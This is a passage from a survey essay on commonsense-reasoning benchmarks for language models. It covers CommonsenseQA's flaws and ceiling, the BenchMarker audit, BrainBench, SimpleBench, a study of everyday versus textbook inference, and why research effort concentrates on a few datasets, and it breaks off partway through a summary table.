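The training questions may also give away answers. The main version of the dataset assigns questions to the training and test sets at random, so sister questions are often in different sets. But this made the test harder for BERT, which scored higher, 63.6%, on another version where the training and test questions had no main concepts in common. Talmor and colleagues suggest that models memorised an answer for each concept, which was wrong for the sister question.

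KEAR could benefit from the same overlap. For the waterfall question, its search might find the two sister questions with the answers "bridge" and "valley", and the model could learn that a sister's answer is usually wrong. Ruling out those two answers and the option with no ConceptNet link would leave two of the five options. Sometimes the search found a more useful match. For the surface question, it returned another training question about a surface, with the answer "tetrahedron".

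Nearly all the gain from similar questions came from CommonsenseQA. DeBERTaV3 scored 87.0% with the CommonsenseQA training set alone and 87.1% with all 17 datasets. We would expect this if the overlap between questions mattered, but similar questions may also have supplied useful facts.

A model can also learn ConceptNet's links before the test. *Align, Mask and Select* (2019) describes a way to make training questions by finding sentences that mention two linked concepts, hiding one, and offering other concepts from the database as wrong answers. *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021) compares ConceptNet with a collection of word associations and warns that ConceptNet has an "inherent advantage" on CommonsenseQA because the questions came from ConceptNet.

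Most of the rise to the human baseline does not depend on ConceptNet. DeBERTaV3 scored 84.6% on the validation set without any outside text, about 8 points more than RoBERTa.

### Disputed answers and the ceiling

The workers' check let many doubtful questions through. Even if only half of all people would choose a question's intended answer, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two checkers will choose it.

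One question is where you may be if you are buying pork chops at a corner shop. The intended answer is "iowa", although "town" is also an option. Talmor and colleagues grouped this with other questions whose right answer is more specific than one of the wrong ones. These made up 31% of a sample of 100 questions, and BERT got only 35.4% of them right. Some of them are fair, but a wrong answer to the pork chop question hardly shows a lack of common sense.

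Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested how plausible people found the answer options to 125 CommonsenseQA validation questions. Five people rated each option from "impossible" to "very likely", and nobody saw more than one option for the same question. On 28 questions (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. The researchers read these questions and found that many were ambiguous or had options that did not fit the question.

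This does not mean that 22.4% of the answer key is wrong. Five ratings per option leave room for chance, and a comparison of all the options can change people's minds. The researchers therefore also asked people to choose among all five options:

| Agreement with the official answer | Problematic questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 70.4% | 92.6% | 87.4% |
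| GPT-4 | 59.3% | 92.0% | 84.3% |
| Yi 34B | 70.4% | 90.9% | 86.1% |

GPT-4 did as well as people on the questions without an obvious problem and only about three questions worse on the rest.

By this estimate, a system that always chose what most people choose would score about 87%. To score higher, it would have to predict the official answer even where most people choose a different one. Fine-tuning could teach a model to do this, because ten workers wrote more than 85% of the questions and their habits appear in both the training and test sets.

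The 87% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the real ceiling could be in the low 90s. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Commonsenseqa*, a list that mixes validation and test scores, gives 90.4% for PaLM 2 and 92.5% for GPT-4o, both with special prompting. If the ceiling is near these scores, the benchmark is saturated, even though scores below 100% seem to leave room for improvement.

### BenchMarker's audit

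In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for three kinds of flaw. They sampled up to 1,000 questions from each, using the validation set for CommonsenseQA.

| Flaw | How BenchMarker looks for it | Agreement with human judges | CommonsenseQA questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies online | GPT-5 reads Google results for the question and its answer | 71% | 6% |
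| Shortcuts | Three models answer from the options alone and guess the question | 82% | 4% |
| Two or more writing errors | Models apply 19 rules for writing exam questions | About 82% per rule | 96% |

A question has a shortcut only if models that see just the options choose the right one but guess the wrong question. A model that can work out the question from the options may be using knowledge rather than a superficial clue.

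By majority vote, the three models found the right answer from the options alone on only 14% of CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 84% on HellaSwag. Taking most of the wrong options from the same part of ConceptNet as the right answer seems to have worked as the dataset's makers intended, at least against systems that do not look the options up there.

The 96% is harder to interpret. Even if each of the 19 checks wrongly flagged only one sound question in ten, independently of the others, a perfectly written question would have a 58% chance of being flagged for breaking two or more rules. The rules also differ in importance, since having two right answers is a more serious flaw than having options of unequal length.

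Ten models averaged 77% on the questions with two or more writing errors and 89% on the rest. Balepur and colleagues take such differences as a sign that bad writing lowers scores. In CommonsenseQA, however, the questions with fewer than two errors make up only 4% of the sample, about 40 questions, and they may be easier for other reasons. Scores were 74% on the questions with copies online and 78% on the others, so the audit gives no sign that memorised copies raised the scores.

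The ten models averaged about 78% on CommonsenseQA as a whole. They included models from Command R, released in 2024, to GPT-5, so the average does not show how close the best models were to the ceiling. Across all 12 benchmarks, their scores ranged from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 88% for GPT-5.

Removing the questions with writing errors from all 12 benchmarks moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. It had also been the judge for seven of the 19 rules, so the remaining questions may have been especially clear to it.

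### CommonsenseQA 2.0

The successor, *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022), turned question writing into a game against a model. A player received two prompts, a topic from ConceptNet and a phrase such as "is capable of", and wrote a statement or a yes/no question. One player wrote that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese, which is true. If RoBERTa answered incorrectly, the player earned 5 points, plus 4 for each prompt used. If it answered correctly, the player got 3 points.

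Other players checked the answers, and writers lost points for questions that failed the check. The researchers retrained RoBERTa five times during the game so that players could not keep exploiting the same weakness. They kept 14,343 of the 144,682 questions. ConceptNet supplied topics but no answer options, so models could no longer identify an invented option by its missing link in ConceptNet.

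| System | Test score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, with five worked examples | 52.9% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 67.8% |
| UNICORN, built on the same T5 | 70.2% |
| People, majority vote (validation set) | 94.1% |
| Chance level | 50% |

Some of this gap comes from questions that test obscure facts rather than common sense. About a quarter of the questions depend on such facts, for example whether California and Utah both have a place called Independence. On these questions, UNICORN scored 60.8% alone and 83.3% when given five Google results.

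Talmor and colleagues also tested consistency with 60 small groups of related questions, such as whether a bird has wings, one wing or three wings. UNICORN answered 68.8% of the individual questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 18.3% of the groups. The group result is better than it sounds, because the groups averaged 5.6 questions, and a model with the same accuracy and randomly scattered mistakes would get about 12% of the groups entirely right.

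CommonsenseQA 2.0 does not seem to have replaced the original. KEAR's developers included the newer dataset among the 17 that their system could search for similar questions, so it served as training material for the original test. Palta and colleagues in 2024 and Balepur and colleagues in 2026 both chose the original CommonsenseQA as one of the commonsense benchmarks to examine.

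## New small tests of everyday reasoning

Since 2024, some researchers have gone back to writing commonsense tests by hand, each with at most a few hundred questions. The questions look familiar and suggest a quick answer, but some detail makes that answer wrong. On BrainBench, the best of eight models scored 80.3% in March 2026. On SimpleBench, the best score rose from 41.7% in 2024 to 86.6% in September 2026, slightly above the human baseline. Both tests use questions chosen for being hard for models, so a low score does not show how often models fail in everyday use.

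### How the questions work

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) begins with a question from someone who has to return a rental car to an agency just across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The person has to drive, because the car has to get to the agency. The short distance makes walking seem right, as it would be for almost any other errand across a street.

If the person were picking up a car instead of returning one, walking would be right. Together, the two versions would work like a Winograd schema and expose a program that recommends walking for every short trip. BrainBench doesn't pair its questions this way. Every question contains a trap and is scored separately, so a model that had only learned to avoid the obvious answer could do well.

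The company Opper AI had already asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and most of them recommended walking. Tang assembled 100 questions because a single one cannot show how widespread the problem is.

### BrainBench

BrainBench has 20 categories of five questions each. Tang based the categories on earlier papers, online collections of AI failures and some exploratory testing. In one category, an object has to be present, like the rental car. In another, an observer cannot see the thing in question from where they stand. In a third, a remark that sounds like a question is really a request.

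Each model received the questions one at a time, without instructions or examples, and answered in free text. A language model then compared each answer with the official one.

| Model | Correct answers | Questions right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
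| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% |

The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. The category scores also fit three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% on the five questions about objects that have to be present, which is 11 out of 15 answers. Ten runs would give 50 answers, so the score would have to be a multiple of 2%. The number of runs affects the last column, because a model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right three times in a row but a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

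The two hardest categories, objects that have to be present and wrong vantage points, each averaged 40% across the eight models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got nothing right in the first category, so the six newer models averaged 53% on it. Each category has only five questions, so one question that every model fails lowers the category's average by 20 points. All eight models got the same three of the 100 questions wrong in every run. Those questions may be hard, or their official answers may be doubtful.

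Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, added about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It lowered scores in some categories, and Tang suggests that longer reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer. But the largest drop, 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics, amounts to only four answers out of 15. Claude's 20-point drop on questions about the scope of a word amounts to three answers, possibly all to the same question.

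Tang also translated the test into Chinese. The average score fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so English phrasing is not the main cause of the failures.

Tang did not test any people and lists this as a limitation. The scores also no longer show how well the best systems do, because all eight models date from March 2026 or earlier and both developers have since released stronger ones.

### SimpleBench

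SimpleBench is an older test with more questions. Its author, Philip of the video channel AI Explained, wanted questions that ordinary people could answer but leading models could not. The test covers space and time, social situations, and what the project calls trick questions.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, so random guessing would score about 17% on average. A model's score is its average over five runs. The standard prompt includes instructions to think step by step and pick "the most realistic answer".

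| Model version | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| People | | 83.7% |

The first four scores come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 79.6%. *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on September 8 by the browser company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 just ahead of GPT-6 Astra Pro (86.5%) and GPT-6 Astra (83.6%).

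GPT-4o scored about as well as guessing would, and GPT-4o Mini scored well below that, at 10.7%, so the wrong options must have misled these models. Longer reasoning explains only part of the later rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.9% without extended thinking and 46.4% with it, although the prompt made it reason step by step in both modes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 27.5% to 41.4% between its June and October 2024 versions, so ordinary improvements in training can matter more than longer reasoning.

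The human baseline is weak. Philip at first wrote that English speakers could score above 90%. The project later measured 83.7% with nine people, all native speakers with at least high-school mathematics. Tabbit reports that each answered 25 random questions, for 225 answers in all. Even if the nine were equally good at the task, the baseline would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Claude Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead therefore does not show that it is better than people at these questions.

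Most questions also had only about one human reader, so when that reader disagreed with the official answer, nobody could tell whether the reader or the answer key was wrong. In one respect, though, the comparison is fairer than on HellaSwag or CommonsenseQA. The human and model scores on SimpleBench are both averages of single answers, while the human baseline on the other two came from a majority vote of five people.

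### Everyday inference and textbook logic

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, a narrower skill than common sense. In some of the problems, textbook logic and ordinary conversation give different answers.

The study uses 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference. Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the candidates, and annotators trained in logic picked the best. The researchers compared four reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems before answering, with three ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. All seven have downloadable weights, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026. The table shows how often the models gave the everyday answer on six of the patterns.

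| Inference | Textbook logic | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and if it rains the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| It must be raining or snowing. So it must be raining. | No | No | 100% | 90% |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | No | Yes | 36% | 80% |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | No | Yes | 3% | 42% |
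| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Yes | No | 13% | 50% |
| 2 + 2 is not 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | Yes | No | 1% | 40% |

Reasoning models made no errors where the two standards agree and mostly gave the textbook answer where they differ. Ozeki and colleagues call this a formalist bias and conclude that such models are not reliable at everyday reasoning.

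It is debatable whether the textbook answers are mistakes. Textbook logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, which makes the blue car inference valid. Most people would reject it because the car has nothing to do with the sum, and some logicians have built systems that require a connection between A and B. In the rain example, someone who says that it might be raining usually suggests that it might not be, but linguists distinguish what a speaker suggests from what the words strictly imply.

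In one item, for example, an athlete is allowed to wear compression gear, and the question is whether the athlete is also allowed not to wear it. An ordinary Qwen3 model answered "undetermined", reasoning that permission to do something does not automatically include permission not to do it. The scoring counted this answer as wrong. The everyday labels come from the literature in logic and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues leave open how well these labels match people's judgements of the individual problems.

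A second experiment suggests that much of the bias lies in how models interpret the word "follows". On the 120 problems where the standards differ, the researchers added an instruction to answer either as people would naturally infer or by strict formal logic. These are the shares of everyday answers:

| Model | No added instruction | Natural inference | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 18% | 51% | 0% |
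| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 9% | 49% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think (reasoning) | 31% | 75% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Thinking (reasoning) | 28% | 76% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | 46% | 64% | 8% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 59% | 80% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70% | 75% | 56% |

When told to use natural inference, two of the reasoning models did about as well as the ordinary ones. They could give most of the everyday answers but had been treating the question as one about formal logic. The two gpt-oss models still gave only about half of those answers with the same instruction.

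### Choosing questions because models fail them

A model that answers 97% of everyday questions correctly gets 300 wrong out of 10,000. If a test writer tries all 10,000 and keeps only 100 of the 300 mistakes, the model scores zero on the resulting test. That score is accurate for those 100 questions but doesn't reflect the model's 97% accuracy on everyday questions. Adversarial filtering automated this kind of selection for SWAG and HellaSwag. Selection by hand is harder to correct for, because writers rarely record the questions they dropped.

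Some test makers openly state their rule for choosing questions. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the makers of that test of expert knowledge rejected any question that a leading model could answer. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% is therefore unsurprising.

Selection can also exaggerate later progress. Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so a question that a model failed once may be one it usually gets right. For example, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's new test of simple tasks, kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. If all five models got a question right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in those 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Such a filter admits many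 questions that models nearly always answer correctly. When the exam came out in November 2026, the top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts.

BrainBench's questions were selected less strictly than those in Humanity's Last Exam. Tang chose kinds of failure and wrote questions to match, and all eight models answered ten of the questions correctly every time. But some of these kinds of failure came from research published in 2024, so the test may be especially hard for models of that period. That could account for part of the 31-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

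A few failures are enough to refute the claim that a model never makes mistakes in everyday reasoning. To estimate how often it makes them, researchers would need to sample questions from everyday use without regard to how models answer them.

### Trick wording and human mistakes

Tang intended every BrainBench question to be easy for an average adult and to have one indisputable answer. Some of the published examples do not meet that standard. In one, a boat needs repair, the repair dock is 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail. The official answer is to sail, but a damaged boat may be unsafe to sail, and a careful owner might walk over and ask first. In another, someone's internet connection is down, and the official answer is to call the provider instead of googling the problem, but many people would search on their phone using mobile data.

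The wording is also misleading, because asking whether to walk or drive implies that both are possible, and a cooperative listener tends to accept this. Common sense includes noticing that one option defeats the purpose of the trip, but it also includes assuming that people usually ask sensible questions.

People make some of these mistakes too. Song and colleagues distinguish failures that people typically avoid from failures that reproduce human biases, and BrainBench includes both. One category covers assumptions, such as the belief that a surgeon must be a man, which a well-known riddle has long used to fool people. Another covers popular misconceptions about physics, and a third covers the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. A model that fails these questions may resemble people more than one that answers them correctly. The models averaged 95% on the exponential growth questions,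 their best result in any category.

The rental car is a better example of a mistake that people would avoid. Even there, Tang argues that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it when a familiar pattern points to a different answer. The repeated runs give some support to this view. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 74.3% of its answers right but only 58% of the questions right every time, so it could often correctly answer a question that it missed on another attempt. A model that lacked the knowledge that the car has to be there would probably fail more consistently.

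### Whether the new tests repeat the course of the old ones

SimpleBench has so far followed much the same course as the older tests. Its author expected it to separate people from models, but a model passed the human baseline about two years after o1-preview scored 41.7%. CommonsenseQA lasted three years and HellaSwag about four. The best systems on SimpleBench are also hard to tell apart. With only 213 questions, luck in which questions were chosen could explain a gap of up to about 7 points. Whether the test is saturated depends on its ceiling, which nobody has measured.

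Models may have improved on SimpleBench in a different way than on WinoGrande. RoBERTa needed thousands of similar practice problems to do well on WinoGrande, but SimpleBench has no training set, and Philip initially kept all its questions private. Models are therefore unlikely to have achieved most of the rise by memorising answers. They could still have practised on related data, since trick questions that embarrass a model spread quickly online and developers can train on similar ones. Hofstadter's objection that Winograd's sentence was only one type of example among thousands also applies to the rental car question. A model could learn to handle errands of this type and still fail on a new kind of trick question.

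Testing each question in several versions would make such narrow learning easier to detect. Humanity's First Exam has 136 families of four prompts, and its strictest score requires a model to succeed consistently on all four prompts in a family over repeated attempts. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this score. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). But only four of the 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models involved visual perception, such as counting mugs in a picture.

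## Why research effort gathers on a few datasets

Most papers report results on the same handful of commonsense benchmarks, though far more exist. Researchers have practical reasons to choose a dataset that others already use, and few of these reasons concern how well it measures common sense.

Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original Winograd schemas, keeps a public list of commonsense benchmarks. Kocijan and colleagues, Davis among them, counted 157 benchmarks on it and noted that new ones appeared often. The part of the list that covers images, *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, describes each dataset's size and construction. One dataset consists of 59,300 inferences about frames from cooking videos. Few readers of commonsense papers will have come across it, while PIQA, Social IQa and HellaSwag appear repeatedly.

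### How unevenly researchers use datasets

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) measured this imbalance across language processing and computer vision in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. Among language datasets whose first recorded results date from 2018, the most-used 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. On average, a dataset in the top group therefore appeared in about three and a half times as many papers as one in the rest.

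Among language datasets of all ages, the top 10% collected as many papers as the other 90% combined, or nine times as many per dataset on average. The 2018 figure is fairer because older datasets have had more time to collect papers. Many benchmarks are hardly used. Half of the 1,318 language benchmarks with any recorded result had results from fewer than three points in time.

Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of all record results. They read 365 papers that cite 20 of the datasets and found 14 with record scores that the website lacked. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. If contributors were more likely to enter results for famous datasets, the website would also make research look more concentrated on those datasets than it was.

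Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same website to find out whether concentration was growing. They grouped papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use this number to measure inequality of income. Here it is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one:

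G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

In this formula, xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues then multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples.

Suppose a task has five datasets, one with 68 uses and four with 8 each. The popular dataset differs from each of the others by 60 uses. The double sum counts each of these four differences twice, giving 480. The average is 20 uses, so the denominator is 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000 and G is 0.48. The correction raises it to 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020.

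With task size and age held constant, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language tasks, and its direction there depended on the statistical model, so it is unclear whether concentration in language research increased. Language researchers also relied less on datasets made for other tasks, which accounted for a median of 27.4% of use in language communities, compared with 71.9% in computer vision. GLUE's conversion of Winograd schemas into entailment questions is an example of such borrowing.

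Koch and colleagues also found that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. One explanation they offer is that large datasets are expensive or need data that few organisations hold. This is less convincing for commonsense tests, since SWAG cost about $23,000 and WinoGrande's workers would have cost about as much. Their other explanation is that a well-known benchmark raises its makers' standing, which then helps their next benchmark. Three of WinoGrande's four authors, for instance, later assembled the RAINBOW collection, which includes WinoGrande.

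### Comparable scores at low cost

A new score is hard to judge without older ones to compare it with. Most early Winograd programs ran on different selections of the sentences, and Kocijan and colleagues left these programs out of their results tables because direct comparison was difficult. Many later researchers report results on only 273 of the 285 sentences to keep their scores comparable. The collection's maintainers have promised never to change it again.

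A researcher who chooses a little-used dataset has to rerun older systems on it or go without a comparison. Each paper that uses a widely used dataset therefore gives the next author another reason to use it.

Shared tests also make experiments faster. In the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework to find out whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Competitors receive the same training data, and a referee scores their programs on unseen data. Raji and colleagues recount that researchers who had been getting new results twice a year could then test an idea every hour.

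Hourly testing requires automatic scoring, which almost every commonsense benchmark allows. *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (2020) describes multiple-choice questions with one correct answer as the usual way to test for common sense. Kocijan and colleagues found that only one of the 48 tasks labelled as common sense in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests by many contributors, allowed free-form answers. They found none among the 56 other text benchmarks on Davis's list. The need for automatic scoring can therefore explain why researchers avoid free-form tests, but not why they prefer HellaSwag to dozens of other multiple-choice tests.

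### Leaderboards and bundles

Ott and colleagues studied what sets popular datasets apart by comparing 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that few papers had used. Half of each group came from language and half from vision, and all 40 had their first recorded results in 2018.

| | Popular datasets | Little-used datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of papers | 14 | 2 |
| Have their own leaderboard | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
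| First or last author at a leading company or university | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Began as part of a competition | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Median number of task types | 2 | 1 |
| Median number of component tests | 2 | 1 |

If leaderboards had nothing to do with popularity, all seven datasets with leaderboards would end up in the popular group less than 1% of the time. The evidence on institutions is weaker. A split at least as favourable to the popular group as the one observed would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and Ott and colleagues tested seven attributes, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a split by chance.

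Leaderboards save researchers work. Microsoft's KEAR team, for example, took both its rivals' scores on CommonsenseQA and the human score that KEAR had to beat from the official leaderboard. But a leaderboard may not be what makes a dataset popular. Ott and colleagues point out that a team that sets one up has probably also made its dataset easier to use.

A dataset can also collect results by being included in a larger benchmark. WNLI, the version of the Winograd schemas in GLUE, collected results this way even while no system could beat a program that always answered "no". Kocijan and colleagues leave many systems with WNLI scores out of their history because the developers had contributed no ideas about the task. Developers who were not working on common sense were thus testing their models on Winograd schemas.

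The people who assemble a bundle of datasets strongly influence what others measure. According to Raji and colleagues, GLUE's makers informally asked their own colleagues for suggestions and received about 30. They dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Raji and colleagues object that a collection chosen this way reflects what some language researchers found interesting at the time, rather than a theory of what understanding language requires.

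Evaluation software has a similar effect. Koch and colleagues mention ready-made programs that run a model on standard datasets with almost no effort. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* describes one such suite, which includes HellaSwag. Adding a HellaSwag score to a paper takes little more than computing time. For a dataset outside the suite, researchers have to write the prompts and scoring code themselves, and choices such as the answer format can greatly change scores.

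### What reviewers reward

Ott and colleagues write that a paper's acceptance still depends heavily on record scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a description of this as the "iron rule" of machine learning, which requires a new method to beat the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) report a warning from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that such a culture could hold back new ideas. As early as 1995, Lorenza Saitta said that benchmarks let researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms.

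These are the impressions of people who know the field well, not the results of a study of reviews. There is a little indirect evidence in the Winograd literature, where several teams with poor WNLI scores suggested that the task was broken. That makes sense if they expected readers to hold the scores against them.

Building a new test has traditionally earned less credit. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, say that machine learning researchers have long regarded work on data as engineering rather than research. NeurIPS, a leading conference, has since opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcome the track but doubt that more datasets will be enough to spread research across more of them. Davis's list already contains far more commonsense tests than researchers use, which supports their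 doubt.

### How WinoGrande displaced the smaller sets

Trichelair and colleagues called the main drawback of the Winograd Schema Challenge its small number of sentences and lack of training data. By 2019 the best methods relied on fine-tuning, which required thousands of examples.

After WinoGrande supplied about 41,000 training problems, the scores that researchers reported changed abruptly. Kocijan and colleagues tabulate the scores of 15 systems built on language models. All nine that came before WinoGrande have a score on the original Winograd sentences, and three also have one on PDP, a set of pronoun problems from books and newspapers. Of the five that came after it, four have a score on WinoGrande only, and GPT-3 has scores on WinoGrande and the Winograd sentences but not on PDP.

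Kocijan and colleagues think some of the neglected datasets are better. PDP has only 122 problems, but people with experience of the Winograd Schema Challenge selected them, and many require deeper knowledge than Winograd schemas do, for example about how a parent comforts a child. For WinoFlexi, online workers wrote 165 candidate schemas, of which Kocijan and colleagues judged 84 distinct and valid. WinoGrande has far more problems, but many break the rules for a Winograd schema.

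Large datasets are hard to write carefully. Davis wrote three schemas an hour for the original collection, so the roughly 22,000 pairs in WinoGrande would have taken him more than 7,000 hours.

Researchers also had a statistical reason to prefer the larger set. If two systems score near 90%, luck in the choice of questions can explain a gap of about 5 points on the 273 Winograd sentences, but only about 2 points on WinoGrande's 1,767 test problems. A real improvement of 3 points would therefore be detectable on WinoGrande but indistinguishable from luck on the older test. WinoGrande also left more room for improvement, since the best system at its release scored 11 points lower on it than on the Winograd sentences. Because WinoGrande offered training data, a larger test, more room for improvement and a leaderboard all at once, researchers cannot tell from its success which of these mattered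 most.

A training set matters less now that developers test general-purpose models without fine-tuning. SimpleBench is small and has no training data, yet its leaderboard covers the leading models. The studies by Koch and by Ott use data from before this change, so the relative importance of the causes may have changed since.

### What concentration costs

A popular benchmark can influence which methods researchers develop. Raji and colleagues give the example of chess, which dominated AI in the 1960s. The strongest chess programs searched many moves ahead on the assumption that each player would choose the best move available. Because these search methods won games, researchers concentrated on them and neglected other problems and approaches.

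Some tricks can raise a model's score on one commonsense dataset but are of little use anywhere else. Examples include recovering the competing answers that WNLI's format leaves out and using ConceptNet to spot the answer option that crowd workers made up in CommonsenseQA.

Researchers pay less attention to what the popular tests leave out. Raji and colleagues note that GLUE hardly covers negation or pragmatics, which is how people use context to work out what a speaker means. Later models did badly on the negated questions in *HellaSwag-Pro*, which suggests that negation deserved more attention, although the scoring method probably explains part of the failure. Raji and colleagues also object that GLUE and SuperGLUE combine knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit and so is too broad for a few tasks to represent.

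According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's account of validity, researchers need evidence that a benchmark's results hold up on different data before they can conclude that a model would do well on other benchmarks. When most papers report the same dataset, they produce little of that evidence. RoBERTa's gain from training on WinoGrande instead of DPR, for example, was much larger on the Winograd sentences than on two other sets of pronoun problems. A paper that reported only the Winograd sentences would have made the improvement look much more general than it was.

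Years of work on one test set might also lead researchers to adapt their methods to its particular items. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, by collecting new images in the same way as the original makers. Models scored about 11% to 14% lower on the new images. If adaptation had caused this drop, it should have been at least as large for newer models, but it was smaller. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slight differences between the two sets of images.

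### The case for a shared target

The models in that study also kept their order on the new images. Results like this are the best defence of a shared benchmark. In another study that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, 16 models ranked almost identically on ImageNet and on other image classification tests. In a third, researchers built a different dataset, ImageNot, and trained six well-known algorithms on it from scratch. The algorithms improved on one another by similar amounts on ImageNot and ImageNet. So although an ImageNet score is a poor guide to how often a model will make mistakes elsewhere, it is a good guide to which method is better. The makers of ImageNot argue that this is enough for tracking engineering progress.

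Koch and colleagues point out that shared datasets also let researchers without the money to collect data compete with those who have it, and that a single agreed measure makes it easier to see which ideas work. They also think some concentration is necessary to find out whether a benchmark is any good. For example, researchers know about the associative Winograd sentences and HellaSwag's implausible endings because those datasets were popular enough to be worth checking. A test that hardly anyone uses may have just as many faults without anyone noticing. Ott and colleagues likewise suggest that fewer benchmarks with better quality control might be preferable.

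For commonsense tests, the evidence that rankings carry over is mixed. Four systems that their developers fine-tuned for each test come out in the same order on WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA, although the T5 versions may differ in size:

| System | WinoGrande | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| T5 | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| UnifiedQA | 89.4% | 79.1% |

These systems belong to successive generations of the same technology, and almost any language test would probably rank them in this order. Rankings are less reliable when models differ in how they were trained. For example, the small CompassMTL beat the far more capable GPT-4 on WinoGrande.

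## Measuring saturation across many benchmarks

Models reached the human baseline on most of the main commonsense tests within about four years, but the date they reached it does not show when a test stopped separating the best systems. Akhtar and colleagues measured the loss of separation directly and classed 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly saturated. That count depends on how their formula treats the number of questions in a benchmark. If the formula used the full number, the count would be about 14 at most.

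| Benchmark | Year | Human baseline | Best early score | Baseline reached | Training data that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (273 sentences) | 2011 | 92.1% | 57.1% (in 2018) | Nearly, in 2019 (90.1%) | DPR and WinoGrande |
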